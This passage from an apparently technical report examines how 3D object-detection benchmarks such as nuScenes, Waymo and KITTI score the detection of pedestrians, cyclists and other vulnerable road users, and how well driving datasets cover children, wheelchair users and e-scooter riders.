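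BEVFormer is no longer new, and the table has no recent lidar detector. Deniz and Koçyiğit report errors averaged over all classes for CenterPoint, a later lidar detector that they still used as a reference in 2026. Its average position error is 0.29 metres, compared with 0.52 for PointPillars, and its average heading error is 17°, compared with 29°. The velocity error fell less, from 0.32 to 0.26 m/s. Because these averages include cars and trucks, they don't show how much the errors fell for pedestrians.

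### Where the velocity figures come from

A single lidar sweep or camera image does not directly record motion. Caesar and colleagues trained PointPillars with different numbers of lidar sweeps and found that its average velocity error was 1.21 m/s with one sweep, 0.34 with five and 0.30 with ten. Ten sweeps take half a second, which is the most past data nuScenes allows a detector to use. Radar measures speed directly, but only along the line of sight, as Fong and colleagues point out. It therefore detects almost none of the movement of a pedestrian crossing at right angles straight ahead of the car.

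The "true" velocity is also an estimate. The nuScenes annotators recorded each object's position, size and heading twice a second, but not its velocity. The evaluation software calculates velocity by dividing the distance between the object's positions in the previous and next labelled frames by the time between those frames, normally one second. If the annotator placed the object 10 centimetres too far forward in one frame and 10 centimetres too far back in the other, the estimate is wrong by 0.2 m/s, which is nearly as large as PointPillars' average error on pedestrians.

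The method also blurs sudden changes. Suppose a woman standing at the kerb sets off at 1.3 m/s at the moment of a labelled frame. Half a second earlier she was in the same place, and half a second later she is 0.65 metres further on, so her labelled velocity is 0.65 m/s. A detector that correctly reports 1.3 m/s has an error of 0.65 m/s, the same as one that reports her standing still. Caesar and colleagues found in a preliminary analysis that labels made twice a second could be reliably interpolated to 10 or 20 frames per second. This is plausible for steady movement but less so for the moment when a pedestrian starts to cross, which matters most for driving.

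Average velocity error also depends on how many road users are standing still, since a velocity of zero is easy to predict. *nuCarla* attributes the low velocity errors on nuScenes to this. It trained and tested BEVFormer on simulated traffic in which every road user was moving. Compared with nuScenes, the velocity error rose from 0.25 to 0.55 m/s for bicycles and from 0.33 to 0.90 m/s for cars, but only from 0.36 to 0.40 m/s for pedestrians. AP and the errors in position, size and heading all improved in the simulation, so harder scenes are unlikely to explain the extra velocity error.

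A low average velocity error can hide a serious error for a moving cyclist. If nine out of ten bicycles are parked and the detector estimates their velocity exactly, an average error of 0.25 m/s means an error of 2.5 m/s for the tenth. After 2 seconds, that cyclist's forecast position would be off by 5 metres.

### Why a pedestrian's heading is hard to estimate

In 2019, PointPillars' average heading error was 21° for pedestrians and 11° for cars, although its position errors were the same for both. Caesar and colleagues attribute the difference to a car's front and side looking less alike than a pedestrian's. A car's long box also shows the car's axis, so the detector only has to tell front from back. A pedestrian's box is almost square from above, so its shape gives little indication of heading, and the nuScenes lidar returns only about four points from an adult at 40 metres.

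The labels are probably less certain too. Fong and colleagues checked vehicle headings by looking for boxes whose front was not one of the shorter sides. This check doesn't work when a box is nearly square.

Overlap rules hardly test a pedestrian's heading. If a detector's box for an average nuScenes pedestrian is rotated by 90° but otherwise correct, its IoU seen from above is still 0.85, far above the 0.5 that KITTI and Waymo require for pedestrians. The same mistake on an average car gives an IoU of 0.27 and counts as a miss. An otherwise correct box that faces exactly backwards passes both datasets' overlap rules, because it occupies the same space as one facing the right way.

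Heading matters because the car has to forecast where the person will go. Suppose a woman is walking on the pavement, parallel to the road, at 1.3 m/s. If the forecast uses a heading that is 21° off towards the road, it moves her 0.9 metres sideways in 2 seconds, which may be enough to put her over the kerb and make the car brake unnecessarily. With MonoDIS's error of 73°, it would move her 2.5 metres sideways. The opposite error can make someone who is stepping into the road appear to be walking beside it.

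A forecast can use the direction of the measured velocity instead of the box's heading, which may well be better for somebody walking steadily. But a person waiting at the kerb has no velocity, so her heading is the only part of the 3D box that shows whether she is facing the road.

### Heading in the Waymo and KITTI scores

Waymo's version of average precision (AP), called APH, weights each detected object by how accurate its estimated heading is. Waymo's official ranking uses APH instead of plain AP. APH does not account for errors in velocity.

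The published formula appears to be backwards. Sun and colleagues define "heading accuracy" as the heading error divided by 180° (π, in radians), which would give a perfect heading no credit and a reversed one full credit. Waymo's official description of the contest repeats this expression. But *LET-3D-AP* says APH is meant to penalise wrong headings, which requires a weight of 1 minus that fraction.

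The 2019 baseline results support this reading. The detector, a version of PointPillars, had an AP of 80.1% and an APH of 79.1% on vehicles, both for LEVEL_1 objects seen from above. Under the printed formula, it could have reached that APH only by reporting nearly every car as facing backwards. With the corrected weight, an exact heading gets full credit, an error of 21° gets 88%, an error of 90° gets half, and a reversed heading gets none.

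For pedestrians, the same baseline had an AP of 70.0% and an APH of 56.1%. Heading errors therefore lowered the score by 13.9 points for pedestrians, compared with 1.0 for vehicles. The drop was almost as large for pedestrians within 30 metres of the car, at 13.7 points (from 76.9% to 63.2%).

More training data narrowed the gap for pedestrians between AP and APH, which weights AP by heading accuracy. Sun and colleagues trained the detector on 10% of the scenes and then on all of them, and scored it on the wider LEVEL_2 set. APH was 30% below AP with the smaller training set (27.7% against 39.5%) and 19% below with the full set (43.0% against 53.0%).

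A low APH doesn't show what kind of heading errors a detector makes. A detector that finds ten people but reverses the headings of two earns eight points of credit out of ten, the same as one that gets all ten headings wrong by 36°. The first detector's errors may lead to forecasts that two people will move opposite to their actual direction.

KITTI's older measure, average orientation similarity, also weights each hit in the AP calculation by the accuracy of its heading (*On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, 2023). The weight is (1 + cos Δ) ÷ 2, where Δ is the heading error. Like Waymo's, it falls to half at 90° and zero at 180°, but it penalises small errors less. A pedestrian detection with a heading error of 21° gets 97% credit in KITTI and 88% in Waymo.

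### The nuScenes detection score

The nuScenes detection score (NDS) combines mAP with the five errors, each averaged over the classes for which it makes sense:

NDS = [5 × mAP + (1 − mATE) + (1 − mASE) + (1 − mAOE) + (1 − mAVE) + (1 − mAAE)] ÷ 10

The score is five times the mAP plus 1 minus each of the five average errors, all divided by 10. An average error above 1 counts as 1. In 2019, PointPillars had an mAP of 0.305 and average errors of 0.52 metres in position, 0.29 in size, 0.50 radians in orientation, 0.32 m/s in velocity and 0.37 in attributes. Its score is therefore (1.525 + 0.48 + 0.71 + 0.50 + 0.68 + 0.63) ÷ 10 = 0.4525, published as 45.3%.

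MonoDIS had almost the same mAP, 0.304, but an NDS of only 38.4%. Velocity accounts for nearly all of the difference. PointPillars received 6.8 points for velocity, while MonoDIS received none because its average error was 1.55 m/s. MonoDIS's larger position errors widened the gap by another 2.2 points, and its better attribute predictions narrowed it by 2.4.

NDS changes little when a detector fails on a whole class. If PointPillars had missed every bicycle, its NDS would have fallen by about 3 points, to 42.2%. The lost AP accounts for less than 0.1 of a point, because its AP for bicycles was already close to zero. The rest comes from the rule that sets all of a class's errors to 1 when recall is below 10%, so a detector that stays just above that level keeps most of those points.

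If PointPillars had missed every pedestrian, its overall score would have fallen by 7.1 points to 38.2%, with 3.0 points lost through mAP and 4.1 through the errors. It would then have scored almost the same as MonoDIS, which did detect pedestrians. A buyer who saw only the two overall scores could not tell that one detector had missed every pedestrian, even though pedestrians make up 19% of the objects that nuScenes scores in its validation scenes, by Deniz and Koçyiğit's count.

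The limit of 1 on each average also removes some of the incentive to improve. If MonoDIS had halved its velocity error on pedestrians, its average over all classes would have fallen from 1.55 to 1.50 m/s, but its NDS would not have changed, because large errors on motorcycles and buses would have kept the average above 1. Similarly, a change to Deniz and Koçyiğit's method cut its average heading error from 1.31 to 1.10 radians, but this did not affect the score because both values were above the limit.

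NDS treats any average velocity error above 1 m/s as if it were 1 m/s, so the score doesn't show how severe a larger error is. In *SIREN-Bench* (2026), a set of simulated encounters with emergency vehicles, every detector had an average velocity error above 3.1 m/s, although position errors were only about 0.56 metres. NDS would score those velocity errors the same as an error of 1 m/s. Even an error of 1 m/s is most of a pedestrian's walking speed, though it is minor for a car travelling at 15 m/s.

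Box accuracy has a large effect on NDS. Deniz and Koçyiğit kept their detector's objects, classes and confidence scores but replaced its boxes with matching ones from CenterPoint where possible. NDS rose from 34.8% to 55.5%. Part of the gain came through mAP, which rose from 29.8% to 41.3% because better-placed boxes also passed the stricter distance limits. A position error can therefore lower NDS through both AP and ATE.

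Some evidence suggests that this emphasis on accuracy is useful. According to Fong and colleagues, *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* found that NDS tracks the performance of a car's planner better than mAP does. The paper measured driving performance in the CARLA simulator by route completion, traffic infractions and collisions.

Scores with the same or a similar name on other datasets may measure something else. Argoverse 2 has its own composite detection score, which *Bridging Perspectives* (2025) reports together with errors in position, size and heading, but not velocity. *WorkIng* (2026), a dataset of motorway work zones, uses the name NDS but leaves out velocity and attributes and divides the total by eight, so mAP makes up five eighths of the score. With those weights, PointPillars' 2019 results would give 40.2% instead of 45.3%, and its lead over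 MonoDIS would shrink from 6.9 points to 3.1. *WorkIng* also merges cyclists and motorcyclists into one class.

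## Which road users public driving datasets cover

A benchmark can test a detector only on the people in its recordings, and most published results use a few public datasets. The table compares eight of the best-known datasets with MicroVision, a 2026 dataset that focuses on cyclists and e-scooter riders.

| Dataset | Place | Sensors | Night and rain | Labelled pedestrians and cyclists | Other vulnerable users with a label |
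|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI (2012) | Karlsruhe | Cameras, lidar | Neither | 6,336 people in all | People sitting |
| CityPersons (2017) | 27 cities, mostly German | Camera | Neither | 23,089 people in all | People sitting or in unusual postures |
| EuroCity Persons (2019) | 31 cities in 12 European countries | Camera | Both | 171,145 people in all | Other riders |
| nuScenes (2019) | Boston, Singapore | Cameras, lidar, radar | 11.6% night, 19.4% rain | 220,194 pedestrians, 11,859 bicycles | Strollers, wheelchairs, personal mobility devices, motorcycles |
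| Waymo Open (2019) | San Francisco, Phoenix, Mountain View | Cameras, lidar | 10.2% night, some rain | 2.8 million pedestrians, 67,000 cyclists | None |
| Argoverse 2 (2021) | Six US cities | Cameras, lidar | – | – | – |
| View-of-Delft (2022) | Delft | Camera, lidar, radar | – | – | – |
| Zenseact Open (2023) | 14 European countries | Front camera, lidar | Both, and snow | – | – |
| MicroVision (2026) | Gothenburg | Camera | Mostly daylight and fair weather | 17,032 pedestrians, 4,772 cyclists | 5,091 e-scooter riders |

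Dashes mark missing figures. The counts for KITTI, CityPersons and EuroCity Persons come from *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues, 2023) and leave out test images whose labels are not public. The nuScenes counts come from *NuScenes Dataset*, a data card that reproduces the official list. The list totals 1.17 million boxes, fewer than the 1.4 million that Caesar and colleagues report, presumably because it also leaves out the test scenes.

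The Waymo row describes the 2019 release. *Zenseact Open Dataset* (Alibeigi, Ljungbergh and colleagues, 2023) lists a later version with 2,030 scenes from six US cities. That version probably contains more cyclists.

### Boxes and people

The table counts boxes, and one person can account for many of them. Waymo's annotators labelled ten frames a second in 20-second scenes, so somebody who stays in view throughout adds about 200 boxes. Each object also keeps the same track number from frame to frame. Sun and colleagues report that the 2.8 million pedestrian boxes belong to 23,000 tracks and the 67,000 cyclist boxes to 620. On average, then, each cyclist was in view for about 11 seconds, and the dataset has little more than one cyclist for every two scenes.

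Waymo's camera labels contain more cyclist tracks, about 1,700, with 81,000 boxes. The extra tracks probably don't represent additional cyclists, since a rider who moves from one camera's view to another's may start a new track.

The margin of error in a detection score depends on whether boxes or people count as independent tests. Waymo's validation set has 202 of the 1,000 scenes used for training and validation, so it should contain about 125 of the 620 cyclists and 13,500 of their boxes. Suppose a detector misses 10% of those boxes. If every box were an independent test, the 95% margin of error would be about half a percentage point either way. But a detector that fails on a rider with an unusual bicycle may miss that same rider a hundred times. If each cyclist counts as one independent test, the margin is about five points, and a benchmark could easily rank two detectors in the wrong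 order.

Papers can also report different totals for the same dataset. Caesar and colleagues report 200,000 3D boxes for KITTI, while Sun and colleagues report 80,000. Alibeigi and colleagues describe the 200,000 as labels on tracked objects, so the two totals probably refer to different parts of the dataset.

Zenseact, a Swedish company that develops driving software, built the largest part of its dataset from 100,000 separate moments in two years of driving. Its staff labelled one camera image from each moment, rather than labelling the same people repeatedly. Alibeigi and colleagues report that these images cover 705 square kilometres, compared with 76 for Waymo, 17 for Argoverse 2 and 5 for nuScenes. The same number of labels therefore probably includes many more different people. However, a single labelled image can't give anybody's velocity. The Zenseact camera also faces only forwards,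 so it misses a cyclist coming up beside the car.

### Children, wheelchairs and strollers

Of the datasets with published counts, nuScenes has the most detailed list of people. Its annotators used 23 classes, and the detection benchmark reduces them to ten:

| nuScenes label | Boxes | Class in the detection benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 208,240 | Pedestrian |
| Construction worker | 9,161 | Pedestrian |
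| Child | 2,066 | Pedestrian |
| Stroller | 1,072 | None |
| Police officer | 727 | Pedestrian |
| Wheelchair | 503 | None |
| Personal mobility device | 395 | None |

Two frames are labelled per second, so one person can add about 40 boxes per scene. The 503 wheelchair boxes could therefore come from as few as 13 people, and the 395 boxes for e-scooters and similar devices from as few as ten. The real numbers are surely higher, since few people stay in view for a whole scene, but they are still small. The same calculation gives a minimum of about 50 children.

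Because the benchmark merges children with adults, its score barely reflects how well a detector finds children. They account for 0.9% of the pedestrian boxes, so a detector that missed every child in the dataset would lose roughly one point of pedestrian recall, and therefore about a tenth of a point of mAP. That is less than the usual gap between neighbouring entries in a results table. The official scoring doesn't require a separate result for children, but anyone can calculate one from the original labels, which are public.

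The 10,000-box minimum excluded strollers, wheelchairs and personal mobility devices. Children and police officers also fell below it, but Caesar and colleagues kept both groups in the pedestrian class because they considered them similar enough to other pedestrians. They could have added wheelchair users to that class too. This would have slightly increased the size errors for pedestrians, because a wheelchair user's box has a different shape from a walker's, but it would also have lowered a detector's score for missing a wheelchair user.

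nuScenes does record posture. It marks 13,939 pedestrian boxes, or about 6%, as sitting or lying down, a group that EuroCity Persons leaves out of its scoring.

The 2019 Waymo dataset has only four classes: vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs. It has no separate class for wheelchair users or people on e-scooters, so calculating how many of them a detector found would require new labels.

More classes also give annotators more to disagree about. *Mixed Signals*, a lidar dataset recorded by three vehicles and a roadside unit, has separate classes for bicycles, motorcycles and "portable personal mobility vehicles" such as e-scooters and hoverboards. Its published definitions count mopeds as motorcycles and electric bicycles as bicycles, but its instructions to annotators count mopeds as personal mobility vehicles and electric bicycles as motorcycles. Someone training a detector on these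 labels could not be certain whether "bicycle" included electric bicycles. The benchmark partly avoids the problem by merging the ten classes into vehicles, bikes and pedestrians. The annotators also drew a single box around a pedestrian and the stroller she was pushing, whereas nuScenes has a separate stroller label.

### Riders and parked bicycles

A person on a bicycle could reasonably get one box or two, and datasets differ in how they label them. CityPersons and EuroCity Persons include riders among the people they label. Waymo has a class for cyclists. nuScenes labels the bicycle as a vehicle and records separately whether it has a rider. *Mixed Signals* told its annotators to include the rider in the vehicle's box.

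nuScenes puts parked and ridden bicycles in the same class. Its labelled cycles, which seem to include both bicycles and motorcycles, number 7,331 with a rider and 17,345 without. The dataset has only 12,617 motorcycle boxes, so even if every motorcycle were riderless, about 40% of the bicycles would be too. The share is probably higher, because many of the motorcycles must have had riders.

Bicycle AP on nuScenes therefore only partly measures how well a detector finds cyclists. A detector could raise its AP by finding more parked bicycles. Reporting a ridden bicycle as parked would not lower AP and would affect only the attribute error, which few people look at by class. *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection* (2026) reports that cyclists make up less than 1% of nuScenes annotations. This is consistent with the annotation counts, in which cycles with riders, including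 motorcycles, make up 0.6% of the boxes.

Bicycle racks need a separate labelling rule because the interlocked frames and wheels are hard to divide into objects. nuScenes labels each rack as a whole instead of boxing the individual bicycles, and ignores racks in scoring. This is sensible, since a full rack could otherwise count as twenty missed bicycles, but it leaves a small gap in coverage where somebody is bending over a lock or pulling a bicycle out towards the road.

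People pushing bicycles are harder to classify. They walk at a pedestrian's speed beside a bicycle, and they may get on at any moment. The labeling rule affects evaluation results. If one dataset labels such a person a cyclist and another labels her a pedestrian next to a bicycle, a detector trained on the first will be scored as wrong on the second even when it detects her clearly.

### An audit of 90,000 people

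Most datasets do not record people's age, sex or skin tone, so Fernández Llorca and colleagues added these labels to six collections of camera images: KITTI, CityPersons, EuroCity Persons, the American BDD100K, nuImages (individual images from the makers of nuScenes) and Tsinghua-Daimler, a dataset of cyclists in Beijing. Together these contain 507,049 labelled people. Many appear too small to judge their age or skin tone, so the team kept only those whose bounding boxes covered more than 6,000 pixels. That left 107,856 people, of whom they set out to label about 90,000.

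The five annotators first labelled the same images on paper in a joint session and debated their differences. The decisions they agreed on were recorded in written guidelines. All five then labelled the same 5,400 people so that the team could measure how often they agreed. Each remaining person was labelled by one annotator.

The results, in per cent of the people labelled in each dataset, were:

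| | KITTI | Tsinghua-Daimler | CityPersons | EuroCity Persons | BDD100K | nuImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 2.71 | 0.32 | 2.34 | 1.32 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| On a bicycle | 22.35 | 86.89 | 6.94 | 7.67 | 6.49 | 0.16 |
| On a personal mobility device | 0 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| In a wheelchair | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Male | 56.0 | 49.7 | 48.4 | 43.1 | 49.4 | 62.9 |
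| Female | 32.2 | 28.4 | 34.2 | 31.2 | 28.4 | 25.8 |
| Dark skin | 2.1 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 11.8 | 18.0 |
| Skin tone unclear | 7.0 | 48.1 | 15.5 | 33.0 | 28.8 | 11.5 |

These percentages imply about 60 wheelchair users among the 90,000 people the team planned to label across the datasets. Some of the 60 may be the same person counted more than once, because the annotation tool copied labels across successive images of a sequence in nuImages.

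The figures for children are less reliable than they look. Any two annotators agreed about a person's age 95% of the time, but nearly everyone in the images is an adult, so random labelling in the same proportions would have produced 91% agreement. The kappa statistic corrects for this and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.42 for age, 0.49 for skin tone, 0.62 for sex and 0.84 for means of transport.

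The size limit may also have removed children. At the same distance, a child 1.1 metres tall covers about 40% of the image area of an adult 1.7 metres tall, so children are more likely to fall below the 6,000-pixel limit. The guidelines also tended to lower the count, because annotators were to mark a child only when they could clearly tell. Still, children make up 0.9% of pedestrians in the nuScenes labels, which had no such size limit, and that is almost the same as the audit's figure for nuImages. The true share in these recordings is probably not far above 1%.

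The skin tone figures are harder to interpret because annotators classified people as light or dark by comparing exposed skin with a reference colour, and they could often see little skin, particularly at night or when people wore winter clothes. In EuroCity Persons, they left a third of the people unclassified. If just one in ten of those had dark skin, the dark-skinned share of that dataset would rise from 1.9% to 5.2%. Missing labels may also distort the gap between men and women. Fernández Llorca and colleagues found that this gap was smaller in datasets with more "unknown" labels, and suspect that annotators chose "unknown" more readily for women.

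The table's figure for nuImages, in which only 0.16% of people appear on bicycles, is probably an artefact of how the dataset labels cyclists. Its makers looked for bicycles when they chose the images, but nuImages uses the same label list as nuScenes, which counts a bicycle with its rider as a vehicle. The audit's sample of "persons" would therefore have missed most of the cyclists.

These datasets may well reflect the streets where the cars drove, though the audit did not compare the images with the local population. CityPersons, for example, comes mostly from German cities, and few people in a business district on a weekday morning are children. But even a dataset that matches its streets exactly can contain too few people from a particular group to test how well a detector finds them. To measure a miss rate of about 10% to within three percentage points, a researcher needs nearly 400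 different people from that group. At the rate the audit found wheelchair users, reaching that number would mean labelling close to 600,000 people at random, more than all six datasets contain, so researchers have to look for wheelchair users specifically.

### MicroVision

*MicroVision* (Rasch and Pai, 2026) covers e-scooters. Between July 2024 and June 2025, their team at Chalmers University of Technology filmed Gothenburg from a bicycle, from an e-scooter and on foot, with a camera 1 to 1.5 metres above the ground on the two vehicles. The dataset contains 8,706 images from 1,984 scenes, with 34,866 labelled objects. The team took only a few images of each object, from different angles, to avoid filling the dataset with repeated images of the same people.

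The dataset has five classes: pedestrians, cyclists, e-scooter riders, bicycles without a rider and e-scooters without a rider. A cyclist or e-scooter rider label covers the vehicle and whoever is travelling on it, including someone waiting at a red light or just getting on. A person pushing a bicycle gets two boxes, one as a pedestrian and one for the bicycle. These rules settle most of the ambiguities in the older datasets, and they keep riderless bicycles and people pushing bicycles out of the score for cyclists.

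A detector drafted the labels, three people corrected them, and the team retrained the detector on the corrected labels before the next batch. This saves much work, but annotators who start from a detector's suggestions may miss the same objects it missed. To check their agreement, the three annotators independently labelled 258 images. Kappa was 0.82 overall, and higher for riders than for vehicles standing in crowded parking areas.

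Rasch and Pai then trained three current image detectors and tested them on scenes kept out of training. The best, RF-DETR, reached an mAP of 72.6%, ahead of YOLO11 at 68.7% and Faster R-CNN at 58.0%. They averaged precision over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which is much stricter than the single threshold of 0.5 in most pedestrian benchmarks. For RF-DETR, the results by class were:

| Class | Labels in the dataset | Annotator agreement (kappa) | AP, all sizes (%) | AP, small in the image (%) |
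|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 17,032 | 0.81 | 62.9 | 43.8 |
| Cyclist | 4,772 | 0.92 | 81.3 | 33.2 |
| E-scooter rider | 5,091 | 0.94 | 88.9 | 49.9 |
| Bicycle without rider | 4,289 | 0.76 | 59.7 | 23.3 |
| E-scooter without rider | 3,682 | 0.73 | 70.2 | 22.6 |

E-scooter riders, whom most driving datasets don't label, had the highest score. This may be partly because many of them were close to the camera, but they also scored highest among objects that were small in the image. So e-scooter riders don't seem especially hard for a camera to recognise, provided the detector has a few thousand examples to learn from. This is encouraging, because the missing examples can be collected with enough money.

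Applying these scores to cars would be a mistake because the images come from cycle paths and pavements in one Swedish city, mostly by day and in good weather, and there is no lidar data. The "small" category also includes people who appear fairly large, such as someone 150 pixels tall and 60 wide, whereas EuroCity Persons includes people just over 40 pixels tall in its standard test.

Even this dataset has no class for wheelchair users. Rasch and Pai also excluded mopeds and large cargo bicycles because these appeared too rarely, much as nuScenes had dropped wheelchairs.

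Another recent dataset, *VRUD* (Wang, Kou and colleagues, 2026), captures far more vulnerable road users by filming from a drone. Its four hours of mixed city traffic yielded the paths of 11,479 vulnerable road users and 1,939 vehicles. These paths are useful for studying how people move around cars, and therefore for testing forecasts of their movement. However, a drone films over parked vans, so its footage can't show whether a car's own sensors would have detected the same people. Several groups have instead mounted sensors on bicycles.

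### Choice of places and scenes

All the datasets in the table come from Europe, the United States or Singapore. Outside the table, Tsinghua-Daimler covers Beijing, and ONCE, which is mostly unlabelled, covers other parts of China. None of the main benchmarks was made in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. Coverage within a country can also be very narrow. More than half of the labelled nuScenes frames come from two areas of Boston, the Seaport district and South Boston, and the rest come from three districts of Singapore.

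For nuScenes, Caesar and colleagues drove 242 kilometres in about 15 hours, at an average of 16 km/h, and kept 1,000 scenes totalling 5.5 hours. They report choosing the scenes by hand to include dense traffic, construction sites, rare classes, jaywalkers and other potentially dangerous situations. A random 5.5 hours from the same drives would presumably have been easier for perception systems.

nuImages went further. Fong and colleagues explain that about three quarters of its 93,000 images are ones on which an image detector was uncertain, with a preference for rare classes such as bicycles and for rain, snow and darkness. The other quarter is a random sample, which they added to avoid strong biases. The images come from nearly 500 drives, compared with 83 for nuScenes.

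Choosing hard scenes is a fair response to the complaint that benchmarks contain only easy driving, but it also means that scores on these datasets do not translate into error rates on the road. A detector that misses 10% of pedestrians in scenes chosen for their difficulty probably misses a smaller share in ordinary traffic. Nobody can estimate how much smaller without knowing how much ordinary traffic the selection left out. A random sample like the one in nuImages makes that estimate possible, but it contains even fewer wheelchairs.

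The scenes that are hard to drive through may differ from those where people die. Most nuScenes data comes from intersections, while most US pedestrian deaths happen elsewhere. About three quarters of US pedestrian deaths happen in the dark, but 11.6% of nuScenes frames and 102 of Waymo's 1,000 training and validation scenes were recorded at night. A detector's average score over either dataset therefore mostly reflects its daytime performance. A dataset doesn't have to match the death statistics, and several thousand night frames are enough to calculate a separate score.

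Privacy rules can also remove people from a dataset. When Fong and colleagues reviewed the 1,000 nuImages pictures with the largest pedestrians, they deleted about 50 because somebody was recognisable at close range. The effect on any score must be tiny, but the deleted pictures showed some of the people nearest to the car. Blurring faces seems to do little harm by comparison. In MicroVision, it lowered RF-DETR's mAP only from 73.1% to 72.6%.

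### Collisions

These datasets contain almost no scenes in which a car hits someone or is about to. Expert drivers drove the nuScenes cars and would have slowed down long before a situation became critical. Even minor collisions are so rare that a few more hours of the same driving would be unlikely to include one.

A detector is therefore tested on people whom a careful driver easily avoided. Whether that matters depends on how differently people appear to the sensors in the seconds before a collision. A pedestrian crossing an empty road at night in dark clothes looks the same to a lidar whether or not the car is going to stop. A child running out from behind a van is different, because very few recorded scenes will have a child and a van in those positions at that distance from the car.

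Simulation is the obvious substitute, but it has its own gap. *CarlaNCAP* (2025) notes that DeepAccident, a simulated dataset of 57,000 frames built around crashes, includes vulnerable road users but never involves them in the collisions. *CarlaNCAP* therefore recreates in simulation the pedestrian and cyclist scenarios that Euro NCAP, the European safety-rating programme, uses to test emergency braking. These scenarios put a person in the car's path, but they are standard situations with simulated people, so a good result is weak evidence of how well a detector would handle the visual clutter of a real street.

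### Private data

Companies that build automated vehicles can use their own recordings as well as public datasets. The first Waymo release contains 6.4 hours of driving, which one test car could record in a day. A company with hundreds of cars can search its recordings for wheelchair users and have annotators label every one it finds.

Outsiders can learn little about which road users private driving datasets cover. Fong and colleagues mention the Bosch Street Dataset, which is more than 100 times larger than other datasets with the same type of radar and is not open to the general public. Outsiders can't tell from its size alone how many children or wheelchair users it contains, and the same would be true of any company's dataset if the company announced only the number of hours or frames.

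The small numbers in nuScenes are thus poor evidence that a commercial robotaxi has encountered too few wheelchairs, but they do limit what outsiders can check. An independent researcher with access only to nuScenes has at most 503 boxes to test whether a detector finds wheelchair users reliably, while a company that has tested this on thousands can keep the result private. Fong and colleagues want future public datasets to focus more on rare situations, which they believe cause most accidents in automated driving.

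## Detection results by type of road user, distance and light

Benchmark rankings usually don't show how well a detector finds cyclists or distant pedestrians, although the benchmark data can. nuScenes ranks detectors by a single score and leaves the results by class and distance out of the default view. Fong and colleagues explain that this was deliberate, because KITTI had a separate ranking for each class and level of difficulty, and most papers then compared detectors on only one of them, cars of moderate difficulty. Waymo also ranks by one average, although its evaluation can split results by class and into three distance bands (up to 35 metres, 35 to 50, and beyond 50).

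### Pedestrians and cyclists

*Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion* (Ma, Peri and colleagues, 2023, revised 2026) lists results by class for several recent detectors on the nuScenes validation scenes. The table shows average precision (AP) in per cent, with the 2019 PointPillars result for comparison.

| Detector | Sensors | Pedestrian | Bicycle | Motorcycle | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
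| PointPillars (2019) | Lidar | 59.7 | 1.1 | 27.4 | 68.4 |
| CenterPoint (2021) | Lidar | 87.1 | 49.5 | 65.9 | 87.7 |
| FSHNet (2025) | Lidar | 89.3 | 60.5 | 76.7 | 88.7 |
| DenseBEV (2026) | Cameras | 53.2 | 48.2 | 45.6 | 63.1 |
| CMT (2023) | Both | 88.1 | 66.7 | 76.2 | 88.6 |
| CenterPoint with Co-DINO (2026) | Both | 89.9 | 77.3 | 80.7 | 88.5 |

The PointPillars figures again come from the test scenes, but Fong and colleagues found a median mAP gap of only 1.6% between the two sets.

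Pedestrian AP has risen by 30 points since 2019 and is now slightly higher than car AP. Adding cameras to lidar hardly changes it, presumably because a standing person has a distinctive upright shape even in a sparse point cloud. Bicycles benefit much more. When Ma and colleagues combined CenterPoint with Co-DINO, a detector that draws flat boxes in camera images, bicycle AP rose by 28 points and pedestrian AP by 3. The average over all ten classes rose from 64.4% to 73.1%, and bicycles and motorcycles account for half of that gain. (The paper prints 66.6% as CenterPoint's average, but its own class results give 64.4%, so two columns were probably swapped.)

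Errors in position lower AP under the stricter nuScenes distance limits even when the model detects the pedestrian, so DenseBEV's camera-only AP of 53.2% for pedestrians doesn't mean that it misses half of them.

Fong and colleagues report that progress on the nuScenes ranking has slowed recently. Some entries could not run in a car because they use sensor data recorded after the moment they are analysing or need too much computing power. The combination of CenterPoint and Co-DINO takes 0.36 seconds per frame on a workstation graphics card, even with the two detectors running in parallel. A car at 50 km/h travels 5 metres in that time. CenterPoint alone takes 0.32 seconds in the same test, and Ma and colleagues note that none of these research versions has been optimised for real-time use.

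### Bicycles on or near the road

PointPillars' bicycle AP depended heavily on which areas were evaluated. It was 1.1% in 2019, but rose to about 30% when the nuScenes team re-evaluated the same detector, counting only labels and detections on or near the mapped road.

The filter helps by removing bicycles parked against walls and fences, which are hard for lidar to separate from the background. It also removes false detections of bicycles caused by objects such as railings and shrubs. Suppose 20 of 100 labelled bicycles are on the road, and a detector finds 12 of those but only 3 of the other 80. Its recall is 15% over the whole scene and 60% on the road, where a collision is most likely.

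A poor benchmark score can therefore understate how well a detector would work in traffic. However, 30% is still low, and the improvement depends on how much of the roadside counts as "near". A cyclist riding along the pavement at 4 metres per second covers 8 metres in 2 seconds, so a narrow filter would leave out some people who are about to enter the road.

### Children, strollers and other rare road users

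The standard nuScenes score covers ten classes, counting children as pedestrians and leaving out strollers. *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* (Peri, Dave and colleagues, 2022) proposes scoring 18 classes separately. The "long tail" is the many classes with few examples. The paper divides the classes into common (more than 50,000 labels), medium (5,000 to 50,000) and rare (fewer than 5,000). The rare group contains children, strollers, police officers, personal mobility devices, emergency vehicles and debris. The 18 classes do not include a separate one for wheelchair users.

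When Peri and colleagues simply retrained CenterPoint on all 18 classes, its average precision (AP) was 0.1% for both children and strollers. Part of the problem was that the network used a separate group of layers for each set of similar classes and could easily memorise the few rare examples. They replaced these groups with shared layers and trained the network to give every object three labels, such as "child", "pedestrian" and "object", so that it could also learn about children from the many adults in the data. According to the later paper by Ma and colleagues, the two changes raised stroller AP to 8.7%, but child AP stayed at 0.1%.

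Cameras made the larger difference. Peri and colleagues discarded lidar detections that had no camera detection nearby, which raised stroller AP to 31.6%. Later methods used the cameras more fully, as the table shows (AP in per cent):

| Method | Adult | Child | Stroller | Construction worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint, plain retraining (2022) | 81.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 14.2 |
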